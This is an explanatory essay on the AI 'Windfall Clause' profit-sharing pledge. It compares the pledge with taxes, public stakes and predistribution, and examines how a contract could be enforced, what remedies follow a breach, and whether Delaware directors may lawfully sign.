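A company can promise its own profits without waiting for a law, whereas a tax needs a majority in the legislature and may then have to survive in court. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders might challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional. O'Keefe and colleagues raised the same problem in 2020, noting that US courts might require compensation if the government took shares in AI companies. They also expected taxation to become harder once a company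 had a windfall to spend on lobbying. That is plausible, but as they acknowledge, the company could use the same resources to fight the contract.

The best argument for a pledge is that it can help people in every country, while tax revenue mostly stays where governments collect it. Google pays more than 80% of its corporate taxes in the United States, which supplies less than half of its revenue, according to the Windfall Trust's proposal *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. The Windfall Trust is a nonprofit that shares its name with the trust in the 2020 report. More than 140 countries once backed a reform that would have shifted some of this money. It would have let countries tax a quarter of the profit that the largest multinationals make beyond a 10% margin, divided according to where their customers are. That rule has stalled, mainly over American objections. A companion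 rule setting a 15% minimum tax rate is going ahead without US multinationals.

The stalled rule would send more money abroad than the pledge at profits not far above today's. An American company with $500 billion of profit on $1 trillion of sales, half of them outside the United States, would have $400 billion of profit beyond a 10% margin. A quarter of that is $100 billion, and foreign countries could tax half of that quarter, or $50 billion. At a 25% rate they would collect $12.5 billion, while the company would pay about $3.7 billion under the pledge. For a company with the same margin and a profit of 2% of world GDP, however, the rule would give foreign countries about $64 billion and the pledge would give the distributor about $268 billion. The distributor could also spend its money in places where the company has few customers, which is where the poorest people live.

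### Letting a tax replace the pledge

A company could end up owing both the pledge and a new tax. If a signatory owed that $268 billion and the United States then brought in a special 10% tax on profit above 1% of world GDP, which cost the company another $128 billion, it would pay $396 billion on top of its ordinary taxes. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that a tax could replace the pledge to avoid this double burden. They thought it clear that a well-designed global tax that people widely accept as legitimate should replace the pledge, and that a badly conceived national one should not.

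Most real taxes would fall in between. If the American tax in the example replaced the pledge entirely, the company would save $140 billion a year and the distributor would get nothing for people in other countries. If the company could subtract the tax from the pledge, it would still pay $268 billion in total, but the distributor would receive only $140 billion. It is even less clear what should happen if thirty rich countries agreed on a joint tax and sent a tenth of the revenue abroad. Drafters can't list every such case decades in advance, and if the contract only required a tax to be "well-designed", the company's lawyers would have a lot of room to argue about which taxes qualified.

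O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore wait until the tax exists to decide whether it should replace all or part of the pledge. The signatory could then petition an independent global body of legal and ethical judges to decide, and the judges would be able to assess the actual tax. But because they could release one of the richest companies in history from a debt of hundreds of billions of dollars, they would need as much protection from bribery and pressure as the distributor's managers. The company would also have a reason to lobby its home government for a mild tax and then petition for release.

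A narrower rule might work better. The company could deduct only the tax revenue that governments passed on to the people the distributor would otherwise have helped. Having an auditor count that money is easier than having a judge measure legitimacy, though governments might relabel foreign aid they were already giving.

### From a global trust to advice for governments

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, tried to set up a global trust in which everyone would be entitled to a share from birth. A small part of the wealth from AI would provide the starting capital. Payments would begin with the most vulnerable people and grow into an income floor for everyone. In late 2024 the Institute was moving this work into a separate nonprofit, the Windfall Trust.

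Yelizarova, a founding researcher there, described the plan as a global dividend. The justification is that AI companies built their systems on public data and a long history of shared knowledge, so everyone has a claim on the proceeds. Yelizarova wants that claim to have legal force. Alaska's government can cut its oil dividend in a bad year because residents do not own the fund. By contrast, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays out $3,000 to $6,000 per person in casino revenue twice a year, protects the payments under tribal law, and holds children's shares in trust until they grow up.

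Yelizarova called the original Windfall Clause "likely insufficient" to pay for the dividend, since companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. She also considered other sources of money, including stakes in AI companies, national taxes that governments would send on to an international fund, and a levy on large companies that automate away much of their workforce. AI developers would collect the levy by making it a condition of using their systems. That would require rival developers to act together, which Yelizarova conceded was a fragile foundation.

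The Windfall Trust's recent work has mostly been with governments. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection of policy proposals for responding to economic disruption from AI, and offers the trust's help in developing plans for individual countries. CSIS's podcast interview with the trust's chief executive, *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, introduces the trust as a "policy accelerator". According to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, the trust helped bring 46 leaders from AI developers, trade unions and other organisations to Washington in July 2026 to look for steps worth taking that year however fast AI develops.

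In August 2026 OpenAI, which has itself proposed a public wealth fund, gave the Windfall Trust a grant to expand its working groups in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists 14 projects that share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000, plus up to $1 million of credit for using its systems. The Trust will also start an international group on economic coordination, the part of this work closest to the original plan. The change of direction is understandable, since a global fund can't pay anyone until a company or government gives it money.

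### Sharing ownership beforehand

Another objection is that the pledge comes too late. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, argue that by the time a company owes a windfall, its owners may be powerful enough to avoid paying and citizens too weak to make them. Saffron Huang is a researcher at Anthropic, and Sam Manning works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which published the Windfall Clause. They want governments and companies to spread the sources of income before the gains arrive, an approach they call predistribution. People would get shares in AI businesses, access to computing power and training in using AI. For example, a trucking company might give shares to a public fund in return for permission to run driverless trucks, and the fund could pass some of those shares to drivers who lose their jobs.

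The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* criticises the Windfall Clause directly. It compares the clause's hypothetical company with the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, which the US government broke up even though its revenue at its peak in the 1970s was only about 0.4% of world GDP. The essay predicts that governments would split up, regulate or nationalise a company long before its profit reached 1% of world GDP. It also understates the pledge. For a company whose profit is 10% of world GDP, it puts the payment at 1.81% of profit, but the correct figure is 1.81% of world GDP, or about 18% of profit.

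These two arguments are hard to reconcile. A government strong enough to nationalise the company is strong enough to tax it, and if no government is strong enough, public shareholders may not be safe either. The argument from power works better as a point about timing. Once a fund has owned shares for ten years, voters expect its dividends and its directors are used to paying them, while a distributor that has never received a large payment has no such public support or experience.

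The economists' case for early ownership holds even if companies follow the rules. Korinek and Lockwood observe that a surprise one-off tax on existing capital would do less economic damage than a continuing tax on the ordinary return to capital, because owners can't undo investments they have already made. But once a government has imposed such a tax, investors will fear that it will do so again. Public stakes in AI companies can raise money in a similar way without creating that fear. They also insure the government against mass job losses. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, as Korinek and Lockwood note in *The future of tax policy* (2026), so its income would shrink just when more people needed help, while shares in AI companies would probably be gaining value. They count windfall clauses as insurance too. Korinek has an unpaid seat on an economic advisory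 council at Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.

Ownership begins to pay at much lower profits than the pledge. A 5% stake is a claim on 5% of profit at any level, and the pledge overtakes it only when profit passes about 1.3% of world GDP. At NVIDIA's 2026 pace, 5% of pre-tax profit would be about $16 billion a year, against $1.9 billion under the pledge. The 50% stake in the Sanders bill would be a claim on more than the pledge at every level of profit, because the pledge never reaches half of profit.

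Public ownership that pays out sooner also costs companies more. O'Keefe and colleagues considered a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and give people votes over them, and judged that its immediate cost would make companies less willing to accept it than a pledge. Buying large stakes would be very expensive, and directors commonly use a defence called a poison pill to stop any buyer from acquiring more than 10% to 15% of their company. The Sanders bill would take shares without paying for them, but it would also apply to companies that became large enough later. Their founders would know from the start that they would lose half of the shares, so the levy could no longer rely on surprise.

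Giving shares directly to individuals may not keep ownership spread out. After the fall of the Soviet Union, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many people who needed cash sold them cheaply to brokers, as Yelizarova recounts. The fortunes made this way helped to create the oligarchs. A fund that holds the shares permanently and pays out the income avoids this. If AI eventually does every job better than people, training will do little to raise their incomes, and only the shares will still provide one. Wider access to the technology, unlike money, could also spread dangerous capabilities. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) includes preventing this in its plan for sharing AI with poorer countries.

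Public ownership also tends to stop at national borders. The Sanders bill would create an American fund, so a call-centre worker in Manila who lost a job to an American AI system would have no claim on it. The worker would have a claim only if a global distributor owned some of the shares, which a company could arrange by signing a pledge that pays in shares.

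## Whether the promise can be enforced as a contract

A global distributor would depend on one company for its money, so it would need to be able to sue that company. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a signed Windfall Clause would bind the company, and they are probably right. It is less clear that a court would award the distributor what it had lost, especially if the company broke its promise before the windfall appeared in its accounts.

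### What makes the promise binding

In common-law countries such as the United States and England, courts don't normally enforce a promise of a gift unless the other side gives something in return, called consideration. The consideration can be nearly worthless. According to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis of the clause under English law, three used chocolate wrappers were enough in a 1959 case. American courts also accept very unequal exchanges, so a distributor could pay the company one dollar, or promise to publicise the company's giving and set up the programmes that will spend the money.

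A token payment, such as a dollar, might make the promise harder to enforce. John Bridge, a law student, set out to test the proposal in seven other common-law jurisdictions in *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, but shelved the project in 2023. Bridge tentatively warned that an English judge might refuse to order a company to perform a very one-sided bargain if the distributor had also behaved unfairly, for example by waiting too long to sue. A real service, such as helping the company with its other charitable grants, would be safer.

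Even if the distributor gives nothing in return, American courts may enforce the promise if somebody relied on it. This doctrine is called promissory estoppel, and it is usually stated as in section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of contract law. In one of the section's illustrations, a parent can't take back a promise of land to a son who has given up his home elsewhere, moved onto the land and improved it. The promisor must have been able to expect that kind of reliance, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid an injustice.

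Section 90 also contains a special rule for charities, under which a pledge binds without proof that anyone relied on it. O'Keefe and colleagues depend on this rule for a Windfall Clause that is purely a gift. Most states are closer to California and New York, where courts still require somebody to have acted on the promise, than to the Restatement, though O'Keefe and colleagues mention those two as states that deviate slightly. Abely (2022), in *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions*, found that only New Jersey and Iowa seemed to have adopted the special rule without qualification. One likely reason is that the Restatement's comments still treat reliance as a way of showing injustice, so judges have little reason to abandon their older test.

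The older test is not very demanding. In a 1927 New York case, a donor paid Allegheny College $1,000 of a larger pledge, and the college set the money aside for scholarships. The donor then repudiated the pledge and died. The court found consideration in the college's implied promise to maintain a fund in the donor's memory, so the estate had to pay the rest. A Baptist church lost its case in 1890 because the donor died before the church did anything in reliance on the pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues think that, even in these states, setting up a distributor or persuading another company to sign would be enough. That seems right, provided someone takes one of these steps soon after the developer signs.

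American courts have stretched contract law to enforce charitable pledges. *Charitable Pledges* (Drennan, 2015) criticizes judges for finding consideration in the mere fact that other donors had also pledged, or in a charity's existing duty to spend its money on charity. English courts treat such pledges as non-binding gifts, and in 1934 Canada's Supreme Court called the American reasoning "unsound in principle". Drennan would enforce a pledge only if ordinary contract rules supported it or the donor had clearly meant to be bound. A Windfall Clause that lawyers had negotiated line by line should pass either test, so enforcing it would not require special treatment for charities.

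Reliance is also a weak basis for enforcing a windfall pledge because section 90 lets a judge limit the award "as justice requires", which can mean repaying only what the charity spent because of the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts often enforce the whole promise, and cite a California case of 1902 in which a tram company that had spent $1,505 recovered the full $2,000. But that company had spent three quarters of the promised sum. A distributor that had spent $50 million preparing for a payment of $488 billion would have spent about a hundredth of one percent of it, and a judge might well award only the $50 million. If the distributor has given consideration, the award starts from what the developer promised.

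Consideration matters even more in English law, where reliance can help a defendant but does not give anyone a right to sue. Lawyers call it "a shield, not a sword". The parties could instead sign a deed, a formal document that binds without consideration. Bridge recommends using a deed and providing consideration as well, because English courts will not order specific performance of a deed for which the other side gave nothing.

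### Who could sue

A signed contract names the distributor, so it is clear who may sue. A chief executive who announces that the company will share its profits with humanity has made no promise to anyone in particular. American courts distinguish a promise from "a mere statement of intent", as Abely notes, and only a promise can bind. A judge who accepted the announcement as a promise would still need to know how much the company owed, when and to whom.

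The voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House, beginning in 2023, show how loose public promises can be. Companies with very different businesses accepted essentially the same list, so some commitments made little sense for certain companies. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), only one commitment, on public reporting, gave the public a way to check what the companies had done. Without a way to check, a plaintiff would struggle to prove in court that a company had broken its promise.

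A single distributor would have far more reason to sue than billions of people who were each owed $49 a year. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the signatory should also agree to pay the distributor's legal fees. American charities generally have a further reason to sue because, as Drennan points out, their directors probably have a fiduciary duty to collect missed payments. Even so, charities sometimes drop their claims. In 2016 Duke University filed a claim against the estate of the donor Aubrey McClendon for the unpaid part of an $18.75 million pledge, then withdrew the claim. A distributor that relied on the signatory for favours as well as money would find it harder to sue.

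Drennan also examined standard pledge forms and found that about 95% did not clearly state whether the donor was legally bound. A Windfall Clause should state plainly whether the developer is legally bound, name the distributor, and give the payment schedule.

### Non-payment after the windfall and breach before it

The simplest breach is for a company to earn its windfall and not pay. Will Greenman, commenting on Bridge's series, worried that a court might then award only what the promise was worth on the day of signing. In the 2019 example, the promise was worth about $650 million at signing, but the company would owe $488 billion in the first year alone. If courts did this, Greenman expected shareholders to force the company to breach, replacing the board if necessary.

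Bridge replied that English damages cover the losses that both sides had in mind when they signed. The rule comes from *Hadley v Baxendale*, a case from the 1850s that American courts follow too. The purpose of a Windfall Clause is to require a huge payment after a windfall, so the company could not claim that the loss surprised it. English judges also generally value a loss at the date of the breach, not the date of signing. Greenman accepted that the rule works when the distributor can easily prove its loss, as it can when a company reports windfall profits and fails to pay. It would matter little whether the judge could also order specific performance, because a judgment for $488 billion would give the distributor what the company had promised.

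Greenman then described a breach that would be much harder to deal with. Suppose company A has signed the clause, and a shareholder believes that one of A's business units has a 30% chance of producing a windfall soon. Hardly anyone else knows this. The shareholder pushes A to sell the unit to company B, which has not signed. B pays in its own shares, and A passes them on to its shareholders as a dividend. A's shareholders still own a large part of the technology, but if the windfall comes, B earns it and owes the distributor nothing.

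O'Keefe and colleagues had considered such a sale and thought it would usually be bad business. The sale price would count towards A's profit, so the clause would apply to it, and A's shareholders would lose unless the buyer paid at least the full value of the technology. But in Greenman's example the market does not know the full value, so the recorded price could be low. Bridge adds that some buyers, such as national governments, may value distant profits more highly than the company does, and that shareholders may prefer cash now.

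The distributor would have to convince a judge that a business unit that looked ordinary might soon earn more than 1% of world GDP, and that A deliberately or negligently broke the contract by selling the unit. A would hold most of the evidence, and its shareholders could have discussed the plan in private. When a loss depends on future events, an English judge estimates the chances and awards damages in proportion, but awards nothing for a chance that amounts to "remote speculation".

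A judge's estimate of the chance of a windfall could change the award by more than a trillion dollars. By O'Keefe and colleagues' method, a stream of $488 billion a year that was about to begin would be worth about $4.9 trillion. If the actual chance of a windfall was 30%, the distributor has lost about $1.46 trillion. A sceptical judge who put the chance at 1% would award $49 billion, and one who called it remote speculation would award nothing. Bridge fears that judges will become worse at estimating these odds as a windfall gets closer, because the claim will sound outlandish until it comes true. Many people would find it less outlandish in 2026 than they did in 2022, but a judge would still have to believe it about a particular company's product.

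Delay may help the distributor, because an English court may value the loss at a later date if the distributor first asks for specific performance. If B has earned its windfall by then, the judge would no longer have to guess the size of the loss.

### When a court would order performance

A court would not have to guess the technology's value if it ordered A to keep it or B to return it. English judges have discretion over such orders, and Bridge identifies three situations in which they would probably refuse. They may regard damages as adequate because the company promised only money. They will not help a distributor that gave no consideration. And they will not make the company break a contract with an outside buyer that acted in good faith, so a sale to an innocent company B would rule out the remedy.

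The argument about money is the weakest of these. If a judge finds the loss too speculative to measure, damages hardly seem an adequate remedy. The argument about the innocent buyer is much stronger. B may have bought the unit without knowing its value, and even if B was part of the plan, the distributor would have to prove it.

English law offers some protection. Courts will enforce the contract against a sham company that exists only to avoid it. They can also undo a sale made to cheat creditors if the debtor received significantly less than the property was worth. But the distributor would have to show that the price was too low, which raises the same question about the odds of a windfall. The court also could not take the property from a later buyer who acquired it in good faith.

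### Pay for certain, or breach and perhaps pay

A company that breaks its promise pays only if the distributor sues and wins, so breaking the promise can cost less than keeping it. Lawyers call breaking a contract for this reason efficient breach. Bridge thinks a company on the verge of a windfall will usually find that breaking the promise costs less.

Suppose a company owes $488 billion for one year and would spend $1 billion on lawyers if it refused to pay. If it lost, it would have to pay the full sum.

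| Chance that the company loses in court | Expected cost of refusing to pay | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $245 billion | $243 billion |
| 70% | $343 billion | $145 billion |
| 90% | $440 billion | $48 billion |
| 98% | $479 billion | $9 billion |

On these assumptions, refusing to pay is the cheaper choice unless the company is more than 99.8% certain to lose. But by the same arithmetic, any company would do better not to repay its bank loans. Companies usually do repay them, because they would almost certainly lose in court and would then find it hard to borrow again. A signatory that refused to pay after a windfall would probably lose too, since the amount would be easy to calculate. A company earning $5 trillion a year would need lenders less, but $9 billion would be a small saving for it, and it could easily lose more than that by angering its staff and customers. Bridge acknowledges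 leaving out such costs.

A company has a far stronger incentive to breach before the windfall than after it. In Greenman's example, company A expects to pay about $1.46 trillion if it keeps the technology. If A instead sells the unit and the judge puts the odds of a windfall at 1%, the damages would be $49 billion. With a 50% chance that the distributor wins in court, A's expected cost is about $24 billion, less than 2% of the cost of keeping the promise. No plausible loss of goodwill would make up the difference, particularly if outsiders did not realise what A had sold.

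### Repairs to the contract

Bridge proposes several changes to the contract, and doubts that any of them would stop a determined and well-advised company.

The parties could agree that a panel of experts, rather than the judge, will estimate the odds of a windfall. English courts rarely overturn such decisions, so the panel's figure would almost certainly be final. If the experts put the odds in Greenman's example at 5%, the award would be $244 billion, which is five times what the sceptical judge would give but still only a sixth of the real loss. A company would want sceptics on the panel, and AI experts disagree so much that the choice of members could decide the result. Choosing them after a breach would be worse, since the company would then care even more about who they were. The company would also know more about its own technology than any panel, so it could wait to breach until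 the experts' estimate was too low. Giving the experts constant access to the company's confidential research would reduce this advantage, but few companies would agree to it.

A second proposal is for both sides to declare in the contract that a windfall is a realistic possibility and not "remote speculation". English courts sometimes hold parties to such declarations, so the company might be unable to argue otherwise later. But Bridge thinks a court would more likely than not strike out the declaration as a penalty. English courts will not enforce a clause that punishes a breach out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. To a sceptical judge, the declaration might seem to make a company pay billions to a distributor that had given little in return and would probably have received nothing if the company had kept its promise.

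This objection seems too pessimistic. The declaration only prevents the company from claiming that the loss is too unlikely to count. It doesn't fix a sum or add to the distributor's real loss. As Bridge notes, most penalty cases concern clauses that set an amount in advance, and courts presume that well-advised parties of similar strength can judge their own legitimate interests. The greater weakness is that the declaration would achieve little. A judge who could no longer put the odds at zero could still put them at 0.1%, which would give the distributor $4.9 billion.

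The company could also promise a special class of shares. English courts are more willing to order specific performance when the thing promised is unique, and they treat some company shares as unique. An ordinary share in a listed company would not qualify, because the distributor could buy one on the market. A special class would need the shareholders' approval, usually by a 75% majority in an English company. Letting the company pay cash if it could not issue the shares might also be a mistake, because a judge could take this as a sign that money was an adequate substitute.

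Shares that the distributor receives only after a windfall would give it little protection against the sale to company B, though. The judge could order A to issue them, but A would no longer own the technology that made them valuable. The distributor would be much safer if it held ordinary shares from the start, since it would receive its portion of the B shares along with the other shareholders. That would cost the company something immediately, which O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to avoid.

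Finally, the contract could name specific performance as the main remedy. English judges are protective of their discretion over such orders, and one leading textbook warns that a binding clause would reduce the court to "a rubber stamp". Bridge expects judges not to follow such a clause. It might still sway an undecided judge, or deter a company whose lawyers were not sure how a court would treat it. The clause is worth including because the distributor loses nothing by it.

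A ban on specific acts might do more than any of these four. The contract could require the company to give the distributor a day's notice before exchanging any rights in its technology for another company's shares. The distributor could then ask a court to stop the exchange while the company still held the technology. The distributor would have to keep the notice secret, since it could reveal a planned merger. A company determined to cheat would probably not send the notice, but the distributor could prove that breach without knowing what the technology was worth.

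### American courts and the choice of law

Bridge thinks the same difficulties probably exist in other common-law countries, since their rules on damages are broadly similar. American courts award only damages that the claimant can prove with reasonable certainty, so a distributor suing before a windfall would have the same trouble proving how likely one was. In several other respects the distributor would be in a better position than in England.

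American courts read a duty of good faith into contracts between businesses, so a sale meant to escape the clause would be a breach even if no term forbade it. English judges rarely do this. Some lower courts in England now interpret an express promise of good faith generously, but in 2013 the Court of Appeal confined such a promise to two specific parts of the contract. An English Windfall Clause would therefore have to set out its purpose at the beginning, state a general duty of good faith, and list the particular things the company must not do. In both countries the distributor would still have to prove what the company's leaders knew and intended.

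The Delaware cases that O'Keefe and colleagues discuss are also encouraging. Judges there may grant an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, when money could not fairly compensate for the harm, including when any award would rest on speculation. The uncertainty that would defeat the distributor's claim for damages would therefore help its claim for an injunction. The distributor would have to show a reasonable fear of a future wrong and act before the sale. That could be difficult, because a company planning to escape its pledge would be unlikely to announce the date, and it can transfer rights in software instantly.

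The contract can use the law of a country other than the company's own. According to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a British developer should look for a foreign law that makes the clause easier to enforce, and developers elsewhere should avoid English law. Canadian law is one possibility, since Canada's Supreme Court treats good faith as a general principle for interpreting contracts. However, the company would have to agree to the choice, and its lawyers would know which laws make the promise easiest to break.

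## Whether directors may sign, and whether their successors must pay

The company and the distributor can choose which country's law governs their contract, but not which law governs the company's directors, which is the law of the place where the company is incorporated. For many big American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, that place is Delaware. A shareholder who wanted to stop a windfall pledge would argue there that the directors had no right to promise the money.

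### What Delaware lets directors give away

According to Open Casebook's introduction to *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson*, some lawyers once believed that directors needed explicit permission in the company's charter to give to charity, because their only duty was to make profits for shareholders. State legislatures eventually settled the matter by giving companies this power by statute. Delaware's statute covers "donations for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes" and sets no limit on their size.

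Directors who use this power still have a fiduciary duty to the company. Courts review most of their decisions under the business judgment rule, which presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision was good for the company. A shareholder who objects has to disprove one of these. The benefit to the company can be uncertain or hard to measure, so goodwill can justify a gift. The rule exists because judges see decisions only after they have turned out badly, and directors would avoid risks worth taking if shareholders could win damages for every risk that failed.

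As a second test, Delaware judges require gifts to be reasonable. The test comes from *Theodora*, a 1969 case about Girard Henderson, who had a company he controlled, Alexander Dawson, give money to a foundation of the same name. A holding company belonging to his former wife sued. The gift was $528,000 and the company's income that year was about $19.1 million, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson*, so the gift was less than 3% of income. The judge upheld it and called the tax code's rules on corporate giving a "helpful guide" to what is reasonable. Those rules now let a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income.

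A much larger gift survived a court challenge two decades later. Armand Hammer, the head of Occidental Petroleum, wanted a museum for an art collection worth $300 million to $400 million, and Occidental's directors agreed to pay for the museum, which would bear his name. The company would spend about $50 million on construction and $35.6 million on an annuity to run the museum, together 15% of its pre-tax earnings for 1988. Several shareholders sued, and one group settled on terms that capped the construction budget and put Occidental's name on the building. Other shareholders objected to the settlement, but the Delaware Supreme Court let it stand in *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991).

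The case is an example of careful board procedure. Occidental gave the decision on the gift to eight outside directors, who received a 96-page legal memorandum ten days before they met. After a judge criticised them for having no independent lawyer, they hired one and reviewed the plan again. But the case is a weaker precedent than it appears, because no court held a trial on whether the gift was lawful. The lower court approved the settlement as "meager" but adequate because it thought the shareholders' chance of winning was very poor, and the Delaware Supreme Court reviewed that approval only for abuse of discretion. The parties never agreed on the size of the gift. O'Keefe and colleagues report estimates of 7% and of 15% to 17% of the company's net income, and neither court chose between them.

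O'Keefe and colleagues found that, as of 2020, no American court had struck down a corporate gift in the few modern challenges. Judges allow such gifts even when a chief executive steers the money to a favourite charity. But directors who would draw a salary from the body distributing the windfall would have a personal interest in the pledge and would probably lose the protection of the business judgment rule, so they should not vote on it.

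### The craigslist case

Anyone defending a pledge also has to deal with *eBay v. Newmark*, a case about craigslist, a website of mostly free classified ads. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster owned most of the company, and eBay owned 28.4%. After eBay started a competing service, the two men adopted a poison pill that stopped eBay from selling its stake as a single block. They argued that they were protecting craigslist's public-service culture from whoever might buy control after their deaths.

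The judge, William Chandler, cancelled the pill. In his 2010 Delaware opinion, he found that the two men had really wanted to punish eBay. He also rejected their stated reason, writing that an ordinary corporation is not "an appropriate vehicle for purely philanthropic ends" when other shareholders want a return. He wrote that directors have to promote the company's value for its shareholders, and that "the 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017) reports that many commentators took the ruling as decisive confirmation that a for-profit company may lawfully pursue only shareholder wealth.

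The opinion is less of a threat to a windfall pledge than that reading suggests. Because poison pills can keep directors in power, Chandler used a stricter test than the business judgment rule, one that required the directors to justify their actions. He accepted that, under the business judgment rule, judges will not question directors' rational belief that a charitable gift will eventually benefit shareholders. Newmark and Buckmaster lost partly because they hardly tried to show such a benefit.

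The reasons a board gives for a pledge matter a lot. Directors would be legally safe if they recorded that they were signing to recruit researchers and make hostile legislation less likely, but they would risk a lawsuit if they announced that humanity's claim on the money came before the shareholders'. Timing also matters, because a judge might well apply the stricter test if a board adopted a pledge during a takeover fight and the pledge made the company less attractive to the bidder.

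Chandler noted that nobody could have objected if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only shareholders. A start-up whose few owners all agree can therefore promise almost anything. Once it has sold shares to people who want a return, its directors need a business reason for such a promise.

### Payments measured against the tax guide

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a triggered pledge might exceed the 10% guide. Under their payment schedule, the company's payment reaches 10% of its profit only when profit is 1.91% of world GDP, or about $2.4 trillion in 2026. In their 2060 example, the company owes $488 billion on $5 trillion, which is 9.8%. The payment does not reach 17% of profit, the highest estimate in the Occidental case, until profit passes 6.4% of world GDP. The payment would far exceed anything a Delaware court has approved only in the 50% bracket. A company that earned a fifth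 of world GDP would owe about a third of its profit.

A change in US tax law makes the small early payments more expensive. Since the start of 2026, under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, a company can deduct only the part of its gifts that exceeds 1% of its taxable income, up to the existing 10% ceiling. Payments in the 1% bracket of the schedule always come to less than 1% of profit, so a company that gave nothing else, and whose taxable income matched its profit, could deduct none of them. On those assumptions, NVIDIA would owe about $1.9 billion a year at its 2026 pace, well under the roughly $3.2 billion it would have to exceed to deduct anything, and would pay about $390 million more in tax than if the payments were deductible.

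The effect is smaller for a company that already gives away 1% of its income, as a typical Fortune 500 firm does. Its existing gifts would meet the floor, so it could deduct its pledge payments. The floor also matters little after a windfall, since the company in the 2060 example could deduct about $438 billion of its $488 billion payment. Nor should the floor affect whether a gift is lawful. Judges have used the tax code to decide when gifts are too big, and a rule against deducting small gifts is irrelevant to that question.

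US law generally lets a company deduct a gift to a trust only if the trust will use the money inside the United States. A global Windfall Trust would not meet that condition, so its founders might have to set up an American nonprofit corporation to receive the payments.

### What the promise costs on the day of signing

O'Keefe and colleagues rely mainly on a different legal argument, that a court should judge the pledge by its expected cost when the directors sign. A payment of $488 billion might look reckless in 2060, but the directors in 2019 accepted only a small chance of having to make it decades later. Judging them by the result would be the kind of hindsight the business judgment rule exists to prevent.

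That cost can be small, as in the 2060 example. The first payment comes 41 years after signing, so at the 10% annual discount it is worth $488.12 billion × 0.9⁴¹, or about $6.5 billion. Each later payment is worth 90% of the one before, so the endless series is worth ten times as much as the first payment, or $64.9 billion. A 1% chance of owing all this has an expected cost of $649 million.

The same method gives very different costs when the odds or the date change.

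| Chance of a windfall | First payment | Expected cost at signing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | in 41 years | $649 million |
| 20% | in 41 years | $13 billion |
| 1% | in 4 years | $32 billion |
| 20% | in 4 years | $640 billion |

The better odds multiply the cost by 20 and the earlier date multiplies it by 49. Even $640 billion may be too low, because the textbook method of discounting raises it to $733 billion. The payment would also be larger if the company earned $5 trillion in an economy of 2026's size, rather than the $268 trillion world economy assumed in the 2060 example. It would then owe about $756 billion a year, and the expected cost would be about $990 billion by the original method.

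A payment of $640 billion is too large for any board to call a modest corporate gift. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves say that signing would not be a breach of fiduciary duty "unless windfall profits were imminent". Signing is therefore easy to justify legally when a company has almost no chance of a windfall, and becomes harder to justify as a windfall becomes more likely.

Directors in that position would have a better argument if they compared the pledge's cost with what shareholders stood to gain. In the example, the pledge takes 9.8% of the profit, however likely the windfall is and whenever it comes. If profits are taxed at 21% and the payments are not deductible, that is about 12% of what shareholders would otherwise keep. So if a company's value came entirely from its chance of such a windfall, the pledge would reduce that value by about an eighth.

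The stock market gives a rough check on the odds. Suppose investors valued Anthropic at $1.75 trillion only because it might earn $5 trillion a year, starting in four years. By the same arithmetic, they would think the chance of that was about 7%, and the pledge would cost them about $216 billion, or about an eighth of the company's value. Investors who wanted a higher return for the risk would have to expect better odds to pay the same price, but the pledge would still cost them the same share.

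A board could lawfully give up an eighth of the company's value if it reasonably expected to get at least that much back. Suppose the directors believed that, without a pledge, there was a one-in-five chance that governments would take all of the windfall. Signing would break even if it reduced that chance to about 9%. The business judgment rule protects this kind of estimate, provided the directors have expert advice and no personal stake in the answer. If they simply assumed the figure, a judge might treat the promise as a gift and ask whether it was reasonable.

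Good records would also help the distributor if the company later sold its technology to escape the pledge. If board papers showed that the directors estimated a 20% chance of a windfall when they signed, the company's lawyers would find that hard to explain away.

### The comparison with stock options

O'Keefe and colleagues support their argument by comparing the pledge with stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. In 2005 Facebook granted a large block of options to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Earlier that year, investors had valued the whole company at $100 million. By 2013 Zuckerberg had exercised the options for a pre-tax gain of more than $5.3 billion, more than 53 times that valuation. The grant was probably reasonable when the directors made it, because hardly anyone expected Facebook to grow so much, even though $5.3 billion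 would have been absurd pay for running a company worth $100 million.

The comparison with employee stock options supports the main point, that courts don't forbid a promise merely because it might become enormously expensive. But a company that grants options gets the employee's work in return, and the employee works harder because the shares might rise. A distributor does nothing to make the windfall more likely, so the benefit to shareholders has to come from the reactions of others, such as customers and governments, and is harder to demonstrate.

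Stock options also show the limits of judging a deal as of the day it was signed. In a 2007 case about Tyson Foods, a Delaware judge allowed shareholders to sue over options that directors had allegedly granted just before releasing good news. The price appeared fair to the market, but not to anyone who knew about the coming announcement. A board that signed a pledge while privately expecting a breakthrough would have the same problem, because a court would consider what the directors knew.

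### A lawsuit after the windfall

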